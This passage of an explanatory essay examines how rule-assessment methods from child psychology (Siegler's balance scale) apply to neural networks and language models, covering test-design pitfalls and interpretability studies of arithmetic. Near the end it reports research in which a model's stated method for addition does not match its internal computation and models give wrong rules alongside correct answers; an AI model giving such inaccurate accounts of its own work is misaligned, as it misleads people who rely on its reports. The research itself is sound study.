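Fitting a blend does not explain why the weights change. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, proposed that they depend on how well each algorithm fits the training data and how complex it is. They considered only two algorithms: a memorising one, M, which uses the training tasks, and a generalising one, G, which assumes that a task could be anything from the wider distribution. In regression, these are the two algorithms that Raventós and colleagues compared. The predicted blend is

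p = s × M + (1 − s) × G, where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

and

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average errors of the two algorithms on the training tasks. K_G and K_M measure their complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimated from the compressed size of each algorithm's code and data. The values of α, β and γ have to be fitted to the networks.

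Memorising makes smaller errors on the training tasks than generalising, but it is more complex because it stores every task. Early in training, the complexity term is larger than the error term, so η is negative and the network mostly generalises. As N increases, the error term grows and eventually exceeds the complexity term, and the network moves towards memorising. Memorising and generalising have equal weight when the two terms are equal. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the N at which this happens.

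Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three values to checkpoints from 11 training runs, then predicted the networks' outputs in other conditions without looking at their connections. They repeated this for many network sizes and prompt lengths. In the regression task, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the outputs. In a classification task, its predictions matched the networks' answers 92% of the time.

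The formula also fits the effect of network size. Larger networks have more room to store tasks, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more. Raventós and colleagues found a much lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, in a smaller network. In the Markov-chain study, when the network's internal representation was made four times as wide, it took 16 times as many chains for bigram inference to appear.

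But Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that networks above the threshold move only towards ridge regression. In a simpler task, predicting balls drawn from an urn, they found that networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. According to their formula, the time this takes grows faster than the number of tasks, so in a training run of fixed length, a long delay could look like a threshold. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller network four times as long and found the threshold unchanged, which makes a short delay unlikely, but no finite run can rule out a longer one. Under the formula, the delay could also be effectively endless if there are so many training tasks that both algorithms make almost the same predictions and L_G − L_M is close to zero.

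The formula would fail on the bracket task. Counting and nesting both fit the training data perfectly, so the error term is zero and networks should favor the simpler rule however long training lasts. Changing β could strengthen or weaken this preference but not reverse it. But depth and seed both affected which rule the actual networks learned. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm's compressed size only roughly indicates how hard it is for a transformer to carry out. Their formula also has no term for the seed, so it predicts the same blend for every network trained the same way.

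### Rerunning and restarting the learner

A researcher can save a network, test it repeatedly without teaching it anything, and train copies of it on different data, none of which is possible with a child. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, took advantage of this to study how one strategy replaces another.

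Their networks saw two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. A network could therefore copy the label of the matching character or remember the label from training. Singh and colleagues used four kinds of test item to tell these strategies apart:

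- **New labels:** the labels are ones the network has never linked to these characters, so only copying works.
- **Label missing:** neither the matching character nor the right label is in the prompt, so only memory works.
- **Label present, character missing:** the right label is in the prompt but attached to a different character.
- **Swapped labels:** the two labels change places, so copying gives one answer and memory gives the other.

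On the swapped items, the networks first copied the label from the prompt, then later switched completely to the label from training. They had learned an unexpected hybrid strategy in which they remembered which label belonged to the character but could use that knowledge only to choose between labels in the prompt. They were barely better than chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but when it was present and attached to the wrong character, they chose it over the other label almost every time. The swapped items alone could not have distinguished this strategy from ordinary memory.

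Singh and colleagues then asked why copying appeared if the hybrid strategy would eventually replace it. They trained a network on data that only copying could solve, and it learned very slowly. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had already finished the ordinary training, and kept that layer fixed, it learned to copy quickly. The two strategies use much the same second layer, so progress on the hybrid strategy also helps the network learn to copy. But they compete in the first layer because they require it to do different things.

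In another experiment, a network was trained on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, and training was then continued on the ordinary data from each of several checkpoints. The network learned to copy for a while before returning to the hybrid strategy when it started from early checkpoints, but never learned to copy when it started from later ones. The same data can therefore lead a network through different strategies depending on what it has already learned.

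Singh and colleagues also got the network to keep copying by using identical drawings for the matching character and the one to be labelled, which made copying easier. In the ordinary data, the two drawings were usually different. The same change also made copying last in a larger network with 12 layers.

Repeated training runs can also separate sources of chance. Li and colleagues combined five sets of starting connection strengths with three orders of the training data, and found that the two factors had about equal effects on which bracket rule the networks learned. In children, differences present at birth and differences in experience are much harder to vary independently.

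A network that changes its rule and changes back between two checkpoints will look as if it never changed. Li and colleagues could examine answers to individual bracket sequences at only five points in each run, compared with about 150 accuracy measurements per run in the question-formation study.

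## When does the design name the wrong rule?

A network can closely match a candidate rule on a careful test and still be following something else. The cause may be the list of candidates, the available answers, the choice of items, or the assumption that the network follows a simple rule at all.

### The true rule is missing from the list

If a system follows a rule that isn't among the candidates, choosing the best-fitting candidate labels it with the nearest listed rule. For example, a network that adds weight and distance can be mistaken for one that uses torque. Hofman and colleagues point out that Siegler's procedure doesn't statistically test how well the chosen rule fits.

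DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, found a similar problem in the question-formation task, where a network can move either the main auxiliary or the first one. McCoy and colleagues had scored only the first word of each question. DuSell and Cotterell also scored the whole question. For an ordinary transformer, the first-word score favoured the main-auxiliary rule, but the whole-question score favoured the first-auxiliary rule.

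For example, suppose a network has to turn the statement "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question. In 60% of its attempts, it begins with "Do" but leaves the original "do" in place, giving "Do your zebras that don't dance do chuckle?" In the other 40%, it begins with "Don't", and it completes half of these questions exactly as the first-auxiliary rule predicts. Judged by the first word alone, the network follows the main-auxiliary rule 60% of the time and the first-auxiliary rule 40% of the time. But when the whole question is compared, 20% of its questions match the first-auxiliary rule, none match the main-auxiliary rule, and 80% match neither.

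In most of McCoy and colleagues' designs, more than 98% of the first words were one of the two auxiliaries, so scoring only that word seemed safe. But regular errors in the rest of the sentence may be evidence of a third procedure. DuSell and Cotterell note that the two rules are among many possible ones. Their most successful network on whole questions was a transformer with an added memory suited to nested phrases. In 32% of cases, it produced the exact question that the main-auxiliary rule predicts, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work. The other two-thirds or so of its output fitted some other description.

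An investigator can catch this by reporting how many complete answers match no candidate, and by testing each candidate's absolute fit before comparing them, as Moshagen and Hilbig recommend. Sorting the unmatched answers by type of error may then suggest the missing rule.

### The answer format hides what the child expects

A child who expects something other than Siegler's three possible outcomes still has to pick one of them.

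Filion and Sirois removed this restriction by asking about each arm separately. Over a video call, they showed a wooden beam with a blue arm and a red arm to 20 children aged 4 and 5 and 20 aged 9 and 10. After a demonstration, each child saw 16 pictures of the loaded beam and said what each arm would do. Nine of the younger children gave a total of 41 answers that are impossible for a rigid beam, and most of these answers had both arms going down. None of the older children gave an impossible answer.

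Scoring answers only as right or wrong would hide such a belief. Suppose a child thinks that any arm with weights on it goes down, and says "both down" for all 16 problems. Filion and Sirois gave each child the nearest of Siegler's rules, with guessing as Rule 0. A guesser has a one-in-three chance of being right on each problem, so this child's squared distance from guessing is 16 × (1/3)², or about 1.8. The distance from Rule I is 8, because Rule I gets eight of the problems right and the child gets none. Despite the consistent belief, the child would be labelled "guessing", a label that 12 of the 20 younger children received. On a distance item in the standard test, the same child might choose "level", the answer Rule I predicts, because the child expects both arms to do the same thing.

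However, asking two questions may have encouraged some children to treat the arms as separate objects, as Filion and Sirois acknowledge. The setup also included a bell, and impossible answers involving downward movement were more common when the bell was below the beam. An earlier study with computer images also found that children predicted impossible movements, so this setup is less likely to have been the only cause. Giving the same children both formats would help show how much the questions contribute.

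Scoring a network's outputs can hide answers too. McClelland's balance-scale network has one output for each side, and Schmidt and Ling (1996), in *A Decision-Tree Model of Balance Scale Development*, explain that two active outputs counted as "balance". Outputs of 0.9 and 0.9 therefore get the same label as 0.5 and 0.5, although the first pair could equally be read as "both sides down". An investigator can look for such differences by saving the raw outputs. With a language model, the investigator can ask an open question before offering a list of answers.

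### The conflict items are too unfamiliar

Conflict items are often rare or absent in the training data, so a network's answers to them may show how it reacts to unfamiliar inputs rather than what it does on ordinary ones. For example, some of the bracket networks followed the first-symbol rule only on unfamiliar sequences.

Test items can also be new in ways the investigator did not intend. In one German task, a network turns active sentences into passive ones. It could learn to move the object to the front or to move the second noun phrase. In the training sentences, the second noun phrase was always the object, so it was in the accusative, the case German uses for direct objects. In the test sentences, it followed a preposition and was in the dative, which often has different endings. A network that had learned to move whichever phrase was in the accusative would still move the object,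 so it would appear to have learned the rule based on sentence structure. DuSell and Cotterell left this task out of their main results because it could exaggerate how well networks follow that rule.

McCoy and colleagues would reply that the test items are meant to be unfamiliar. If the training data fit both rules equally well, the network's answers to new items show which rule it tends to learn. This is a good argument about how a network generalises, but it does not show that the network was already using that rule on ordinary inputs, where both rules give the same answers.

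The best control is a set of items that are as unfamiliar as the conflict items but on which the rules agree. On the balance scale, these are problems with more weight and more distance on the same side. When most training problems have equal distances, these problems are as rare in training as conflict items. If a network answers them correctly but fails the conflict items, unequal distances alone don't explain its errors. Hofman and colleagues used such problems to screen the children who played their online game, and kept only 667 who averaged 93% correct.

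For question formation, the control could be statements with the same auxiliary in both clauses, such as "Your zebras that do dance do chuckle", where both rules predict "Do" as the first word. A network that got these wrong would probably be reacting to the unfamiliar structure. McCoy and colleagues left these sentences out because they do not separate the rules.

### The losing cue may still have been learned

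A network that follows weight whenever weight and distance disagree may have learned nothing about distance, or may have learned about it but given it less influence. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, makes a similar objection to research on human reasoning. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and study them with problems on which intuition and logic give different answers. Feiman compares this to studying how people walk by shackling a heavy weight to their ankles, which makes some of them fall over but reveals little about how they walk without it.

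Feiman's main example is Piaget's research on number. Piaget showed children two identical rows of coins, and they correctly said the rows had the same number. When he spread one row out so that it looked longer, children as old as six said the numbers were different. Piaget concluded that they could not think about number separately from properties such as length. Later researchers found that much younger children understand a lot about number. They used new tasks that prevented children from relying on length but did not include a misleading cue, and they did not have to work out exactly why Piaget's task was so hard.

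Feiman accepts that conflict tests are excellent for studying interference itself. They are also enough for many uses of rule assessment. To predict whether an agent will go to the coin or to the end of the level, an investigator needs to know only which cue it follows when the two conflict. But that result doesn't show that the agent never learned the other cue. The dispute over shape and texture in image classifiers was partly about this inference.

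Conflict tests can also provide evidence about the losing cue if the experimenter records more than the final answer. *Biased but in Doubt* uses confidence ratings to argue that people take the correct principle into account even when they answer wrongly. In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judged either whether an argument was logically valid or whether its conclusion was believable. Conflict interfered more with judgements of validity, but the results suggest that people start some logical processing even when asked to judge believability. In the experiments in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, people still accepted valid inferences more often than invalid ones when they had to answer under a short deadline or while doing a second task.

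Other researchers doubt this evidence, arguing, for example, that the conflict problems also differed from the others in content or format. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences* discusses experiments in which people only rated how much they liked a statement. Those with less working memory available found it harder to distinguish valid from invalid items, which would be surprising if the effect of validity were purely intuitive.

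Testing the losing cue alone is simpler. Siegler's distance items do this by putting the same number of weights on both sides. A network that fails every conflict-distance item but gets every distance item right has learned something about distance. The investigator can also compare the network's outputs on conflict items with its outputs on items where the cues agree. If the network still answers "left" but by a smaller margin when the weights on the right are farther from the fulcrum, distance is affecting its output.

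Language models make some of the same reasoning errors as people. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) point out that these errors could come from interference from a misleading belief or from a deeper problem with how the models handle logic. They therefore used a task without a misleading belief. A model was given descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle", some labelled with a made-up word such as "wudsy", and had to work out what the word meant, for example "blue or small, but not both". Over four experiments, language models fitted human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which had logical operations built in. A poor result on problems where belief and logic conflict would not have ruled out this ability.

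### The wording or the position of the answer decides

A language model may choose an answer because of its letter or position in the list. If the torque rule's answer is always option A, a model that always picks A will appear to multiply weight by distance.

*Consistency Without Alignment* (Huynh, 2026) reports an extreme case in a game where a model chooses the best clue from a short menu. Each question appeared with the options in two orders. When the models answered with a letter, their choices of clue were no more consistent between the two orders than chance, in all 32 combinations of model, menu and label style. In 11 of these, the model picked the same letter every time. The label styles "(A)" and "A" produced the same choice only 65% of the time.

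The main experiment compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each option, rather than to its letter. But a short option tends to be more probable than a long one, whatever the question. Huynh used three scoring methods, two of which tried to correct for this, and they agreed on the chosen option only about 60% of the time. A diagnosis that changes with the scoring method is unreliable.

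Rotating the answer options and rewording the questions will catch most of these effects. If the network's choices follow an option's position, the investigator has measured a preference for a position. Choices that change with the wording are harder to interpret, because people also respond differently to different wordings of a problem, and a new wording may change the problem itself. At least one set of rewordings should therefore leave every candidate rule's prediction unchanged.

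#### Test items in the training data

Published test items may also have been in a model's training data, along with the correct answers. A model trained after the HANS sentence pairs or the car-wash question appeared could therefore answer them correctly without applying any general rule. Extra training on HANS-like pairs had a similar effect on BERT, which then did well on the kinds of pair it was trained on but failed completely on some passive sentences left out of that training.

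Loo and colleagues chose their made-up words and lists of objects partly because such material is unlikely to resemble a model's training data. An investigator can go further by writing new items with the same structure as the published ones and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. A much higher score on the published items suggests that the model has memorised some of them. It also helps to edit a well-known item so that the remembered answer becomes wrong, as in the paired questions that replace a couch with a lamp.

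### No simple rule describes the system

A model can give steady, item-dependent answers without following any of the candidate rules, as Huynh's clue-giving experiment shows.

The model sees two lists of ten objects and learns which pair, one object from each list, is the secret target. It has to help a partner identify the pair by sending one description from a fixed menu. One candidate rule is to send the description that fits the pair best. The other is to send the description that best distinguishes the pair from the other 99 possible pairs. The partner's probability for the right pair is

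P(pair | description) = fit to the pair ÷ total fit to all 100 pairs

For a grapefruit and a faucet, "about the size of a football" has the best fit, 1.00, but it also fits many other objects. "About the size of a chicken egg" has a fit of 0.58 but applies to fewer objects. If the fits across all pairs totaled, say, 40 for the football description and 15 for the egg description, the right pair would have a probability of 2.5% under the first and 3.9% under the second. Selecting by best fit therefore gives the football description, while selecting by the probability of the right pair gives the egg description.

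Huynh gave seven language models 125 items about size on which the rules disagree, and scored each model with three methods, which produced 21 results. To test whether a model responded to the item, Huynh counted how often it chose the same description when the menu order changed, then subtracted the agreement that its general preferences would produce. Without this correction, a model that picks one option 93% of the time would make the same choice about 87% of the time even if it ignored the objects. All 21 results were still above zero after the subtraction, so the models' choices did depend on the objects.

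Yet the choices often matched neither rule. On a scale of how well the description identified the pair, following the second rule scores 1, following the first scores 0.69 on average, and choosing at random scores 0.46. The models scored between 0.46 and 0.67, and 8 of the 21 results were statistically indistinguishable from random choice. How strongly a model responded to the items correlated at only 0.30 with how far it was from random.

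A system can be consistent and still look random. Suppose a network doing the balance-scale task answers "left" when the left side has an odd number of weights and "right" when it has an even number. It always gives the same answer to the same item, and it uses both answers across items. But it is right on only 277 of the 576 problems on which the beam tips (48%), slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

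Huynh could not identify what the models were responding to. The evidence is also narrow, because the largest models had only 8 billion parameters and three of the four menus showed no reliable response to the items. The other 13 results were better than random, and the best was 91% of the way from random choice to the best-fit rule. The experiment shows that consistency alone is not enough. Investigators can calculate in advance what each rule and a random guesser would score, then compare the model's score with those.

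#### Language without strict rules

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that many language tests are based on the mistaken assumption that people produce and understand language by applying general rules to words. In their view, people use a very large network of learned patterns, called constructions, each with its own limits and typical uses. For example, people say "50 is the new 40", but "103 is the new 101" makes little sense, although both follow the pattern "X is the new Y". Similarly, a rule that a green thing must be green in colour fails for green tea, which is closer to yellow.

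If this is right, a model that breaks a strict rule may be behaving as people do. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a study that found poor agreement between models' judgements of sentences and fixed labels of "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". Other researchers compared the models with people's graded judgements of the same sentences and found a strong positive correlation.

The argument is weaker for tasks with a definite correct procedure. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that rules are essential in mathematics, logic and programming, and the torque rule is correct whatever children or networks do. The argument is also weaker when people agree with the official answers. Linguists nearly always did on HANS, so we can't dismiss BERT's failures there as normal human flexibility.

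An investigator can check whether the official answers are reasonable by giving the same items to people. Weissweiler and colleagues recommend adapting sentences from real texts, having people rate how natural and plausible they are, and varying the context systematically. If people's answers change with the context, a model's answers probably should too, and a graded description may fit both sets of answers better than any rule.

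Graded answers do not prove that a system has no rules. Schmidt and Ling trained a program that builds a tree of simple tests and follows one branch at a time to an answer. The program still did better on problems with large torque differences, a pattern researchers had often treated as evidence against rules.

### The diagnosis does not transfer to similar items

Siegler's method assumes that all items of one type are interchangeable. The torque-difference effect casts doubt on this, because children can receive a more advanced diagnosis when the test has larger torque differences.

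A network that follows one graded rule can be diagnosed as following Rule I or Rule II, depending on how large the distance differences in the test are. Suppose a network uses the weighted sum, θ, that Hofman and colleagues fitted to children's answers. It multiplies the difference in weight by 0.9 and the difference in distance by 0.1, and answers "balance" whenever θ is within 0.25 of zero. On conflict items, it always picks the side with more weight. On distance items, θ is 0.1 or 0.2 when the distances differ by one or two pegs, so the network answers "balance", as Rule I predicts. When they differ by three or four, θ is 0.3 or 0.4, so the network picks the correct side, as Rule II predicts.

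Hofman and colleagues tested whether items of the same type were equally difficult. For each type, they divided the children into classes according to their answers. A model in which all items of a type were equally difficult was best for 8 of the 13 classes on the paper test, but for only 2 of the 8 classes in the timed online game. The assumption of equal difficulty may therefore hold in one version of a task but not in another.

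The format of the question can matter too. When Filion and Sirois asked children about each arm separately, the usual advantage of a large torque difference largely disappeared. Children got 59% of problems right when the torque difference was large and 55% right when the weights and distances were small, a gap that was not statistically significant.

Using a range of items makes the diagnosis depend less on which items happen to be chosen. Shultz and Schmidt (1991), in *A Cascade-Correlation model of balance scale phenomena*, balanced their test problems for torque difference for this reason. But an average over a balanced test can still hide the pattern in the weighted-sum example, where the network gets distance items right when the difference is large and wrong when it is small. A stricter check is to diagnose the network on one set of items and then predict its individual answers to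 a second set of the same types, with different numbers of weights and different distances.

A diagnosis is even less likely to transfer to a different task. The transformers that DuSell and Cotterell trained tended to follow the structural rule when forming German questions and English passives. When changing the tense of English verbs, they tended to make each verb agree with the nearest preceding noun, even if it was not the subject.

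The table lists a symptom and a check for each of these failures.

| Failure | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| True rule not on the list | Many complete answers match no candidate, or errors form a pattern | Test absolute fit and sort the unmatched answers |
| Answer format too narrow | Diagnosis changes when the system can answer freely | Use an open format and save raw outputs |
| Items too unfamiliar | Errors also appear on new items where the rules agree | Add equally unfamiliar control items |
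| Losing cue mistaken for an unlearned one | Cue loses every conflict but works alone | Test each cue separately |
| Wording, position or memory decides | Answers follow the label, or published items get much higher scores | Rotate answers, reword questions and write new items |
| No simple rule fits | Answers are consistent but no closer to any rule than random ones | Compare with random choice, human answers and a graded rule |
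| Diagnosis does not transfer | Items of one type get different answers | Predict individual answers to a second set |

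## Does a correct diagnosis show how the network computes its answers?

A network that gives the torque rule's answer to all 625 balance problems follows the rule but doesn't necessarily use it. Psychologists have the same difficulty with children. In 1989 Hayne Reese proposed six criteria for telling a child who has a rule from one whose behaviour merely complies with it, and Jansen and colleagues applied them to Siegler's rules. Most of them carry over to networks:

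| Criterion | Evidence in a child | Test on a network |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answers match the rule's predictions | Make the same comparison |
| Regularity | Different parts of the test show the same pattern | Compare two sets of items of the same types |
| Discontinuity | One rule replaces another abruptly | Compare closely spaced checkpoints |
| Awareness | The child can state the rule | Possible only if the network produces language |
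| More than one kind of behaviour | Response times fit the rule as well as answers do | Use the network's output scores |
| Generalisation | The rule appears in other tasks | Possible only if the network can take other tasks |

Discontinuity is weak evidence in a network, since McClelland's changed rules quickly even though its connections changed gradually.

Jansen and colleagues set aside the criterion of awareness and concluded that Rule I meets all the others. Rule II did less well, because children whose answers fitted it took unexpectedly long on conflict items, where the rule requires them only to compare the numbers of weights. They were apparently considering distance too, even though it didn't change their answers.

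Two procedures can even agree on every answer. Suppose one child adds weight and distance on each side. A second child imagines moving the larger pile outwards one peg at a time, removing a weight at each step, until the two sides match in weight or in distance. With 4 weights on peg 1 against 2 on peg 3, two steps turn the larger pile into 2 weights on peg 3, so both children predict balance. Each step leaves the sum of weight and distance unchanged, so the procedures agree on every conflict item, and no choice of items can distinguish them by their answers. Response times might distinguish them, because the second child should take longer when there are more steps.

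Other measures can also be hard to interpret. Zimmerman and Croker (2014), in *Cognitive Dynamics on the Balance-Scale Task*, recorded the mouse movements of 154 students as they clicked "left" or "right". The mouse strayed further towards the wrong option when the two torques were close. They favour the view that Siegler's rules describe people's behaviour without governing it. But torque difference explained only 9% of the variation in how far the mouse strayed, and someone who calculates and compares the torques might also hesitate when they are close. An investigator can examine a neural network's computation directly.

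### Inside a balance-scale network

Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale*, trained a network with four hidden units on all 625 problems until it got every one right. Judged by its answers, the network follows the torque rule. They then compared the total input to each hidden unit with two formulas: the difference in torque between the sides, and the difference between the sides' sums of weight and distance. In absolute value, the correlation with the torque difference was 0.92 for three units and 0.87 for the fourth. The correlation with the difference in sums was higher, at 0.97 for the same three units and 0.92 for the fourth.

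Zimmerman had counted 52 problems in the set on which the addition rule fails, and the network got those right too. Dawson and Zimmerman later concluded that the hidden units were applying the addition rule, and that this rule solves every problem in the set, because the units can only add up the signals they receive.

Logarithms are a better explanation. The network has a separate input unit for each peg and for each extra weight, so training can give each unit its own connection strength. If these strengths grow like logarithms, adding them amounts to multiplying weight by distance, because log(weight) + log(distance) = log(weight × distance). Across the 625 problems, a unit that added logarithms would have a correlation of 0.97 with the difference in sums and 0.92 with the difference in torque. Three of the four units have these correlations, and so does the fourth once one unusual problem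 is left out. A unit that added plain weight and distance would have correlations of 1.00 and 0.95.

Some of the connection strengths in Zimmerman's thesis also fit this explanation. For one hidden unit, moving the right-hand pile from peg 1 to peg 5 changes the input by 6.4. If the unit added weights and pegs, each extra peg or weight would change the input by 1.6. If it added their logarithms, a second weight would change the input by 6.4 × log 2 ÷ log 5, or 2.8, which matches the actual value.

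The network therefore probably does compare products, in a form that neither formula matched exactly, though addition came closer. Even though the investigators could see inside the network, the 52 problems were useful because they ruled out plain addition before anyone examined the network's connections.

Dawson and Zimmerman also grouped the problems by the activity each one produced in the hidden units. They found seven groups, three for each side going down and one for balance. The groups depended on the size of the torque difference and did not match Siegler's item types. So a network can give the answers that a chain of yes-or-no decisions predicts without sorting the problems the way that chain does.

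### Two ways to add on a clock

In modular addition, the count starts again after a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to do this with the numbers 0 to 58 in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and examined two networks in detail. Both could get every sum right, so none of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers was a diagnostic item.

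Both networks represented each number *a* as a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). Here *w* is 2π*k*/59 for some whole number *k*. In what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, a network then adds the two angles:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Multiply their coordinates to find the point for the sum. Its first coordinate is cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*, and its second is sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
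3. Give each possible answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), and choose the highest.

The Pizza algorithm avoids the multiplication:

1. Place *a* and *b* on the circle.
2. Find the midpoint between them. Its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, and the line through it and the centre depends only on the sum.
3. Use absolute values, which are easy for a network to compute, to give each answer *c* a score of about |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), and choose the highest.

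The extra factor in the Pizza score is the same for every possible *c*, so it does not change which answer wins unless it is zero. But it does change the winning score. The table shows this for a 12-hour clock with a single circle:

| Sum | Correct answer | Clock score for it | Pizza score for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

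In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and the Pizza algorithm gives every answer a score of zero. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite. The networks also used several circles with different values of *k*, so one circle could compensate for pairs that another handled poorly.

Zhong and colleagues turned this difference into a measurement called distance irrelevance. They took the score for the correct answer on every pair and calculated

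*q* = (average spread of scores among pairs with the same *a* − *b*) ÷ (spread among all pairs)

Spread here means the standard deviation. If the scores depend mainly on *a* − *b*, as in the Pizza algorithm, *q* is close to 0. One network had a *q* of 0.17 and the other had 0.85. This method is much like rule assessment, but it compares the networks' scores because their answers are identical.

Another measurement, which requires access to the network's internal representations, compares how the score responds to small changes in the representation of each number. The Pizza algorithm treats the two numbers alike, whereas the Clock algorithm generally does not. The two responses were 99% similar in the network with the low *q* and 33% similar in the other.

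The networks differed because of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer relate one part of its input to another. The Clock network had ordinary attention, while the Pizza network's attention was fixed, so it couldn't easily multiply. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these two settings, networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other.

Even so, only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all. The others also got every held-out sum right, but Zhong and colleagues didn't work out how.

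### One algorithm or several?

Researchers have since disputed that Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one general method. The method resembles a theorem about remainders, in which each remainder leaves several possible numbers but only one number fits them all. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. McCracken and colleagues found that each group of neurons narrows the answer to numbers that lie close together on one circle, and that several circles together single out the right one. They compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that carry out the same search procedure but store their data differently.

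In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock algorithm does not arise naturally in training. They downloaded the Clock and Pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues and examined groups of neurons in the layer after attention. In both networks, the neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. Neurons in both were also most active when *a* and *b* were close, a pattern that was supposed to identify Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were again nearly indistinguishable on this measure. A network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding their representations first, formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

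This is strong evidence that the networks have more in common than their two names suggest. They aren't identical, though, because the scores of Zhong and colleagues' two networks still depended on *a* − *b* to very different degrees. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail an algorithm's description should include. The same question arises for the balance-scale network, because adding logarithms can be described as multiplication or as addition, depending on the level of description. An investigator who claims that a network uses a rule should therefore say which steps and intermediate results the claim includes.

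### Arithmetic by many small rules

Large language models may do arithmetic without a structure as simple as a circle. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". They used a technique called activation patching. They ran the model on this problem but replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". The component mattered if this lowered the probability of 158, the answer to the first problem, or raised the probability of 38, the answer to the second.

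A small part of the model reproduced 96% of its performance on these problems, measured by the score for the correct answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, accounted for most of this performance. Many responded to simple patterns in the numbers. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into types like this. They concluded that the model combines many narrow heuristics rather than applying a general algorithm or simply recalling memorised sums.

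A model that works this way can still follow the rules of subtraction on every problem in a test. However, the test here included only problems the model had answered correctly, so they give little evidence about where the heuristics fail. A useful diagnostic test would check whether errors are concentrated on problems that few of the heuristics cover.

The contrast between heuristics and an algorithm may also be less sharp than it sounds. A neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 leaves 31 possibilities, and another that favoured results ending in 8 would leave only 158, 168 and 178. Combining constraints in this way is much like the method McCracken and colleagues describe, but their networks use a regular set of circles that covers every sum, whereas a collection of separate heuristics could miss some.

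### Asking the model

Siegler could ask children how they had solved a problem, and other evidence sometimes supported their accounts, such as solution times in his study of addition. But Jansen and colleagues describe work by Siegler and Elsbeth Stern in which response times revealed a new strategy before children could report it.

A language model's account of its own method may not describe its computation at all. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum and another found its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, so the model could have learned the explanation from text and learned its actual method separately,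 through practice at producing the right number.

Carrying also gives 95, so checking the explanation against the answer would not have exposed the mismatch, but the pattern of errors might. Forgetting to carry makes the total 10 too low, and only in sums that involve a carry. A poor estimate of the sum's size could make the answer 10 too low or 10 too high, with or without a carry.

Stated rules are more useful when they differ from the expected one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 coloured-grid puzzles and asked for both the rule and the resulting grid. The models received each grid as a table of numbers standing for colours, while people saw pictures. OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 76% of the puzzles when it could run code, compared with 73% for people. But about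 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on a pattern the designers hadn't intended. For people, the figure was about 7%, although another 19% or so of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that encodes their colour, and removing the first two. This rule worked on all the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the least common colours and choosing the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the correct grid. Renumbering the colours would have made this rule and the intended one give different answers.

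Accuracy could also understate how often a model found the intended rule. When given the puzzles as images, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and produced the right grid for 5.8%. An investigator who saw only the grids would have concluded that these models rarely found the rule, when in many cases they found it but could not apply it to the image.

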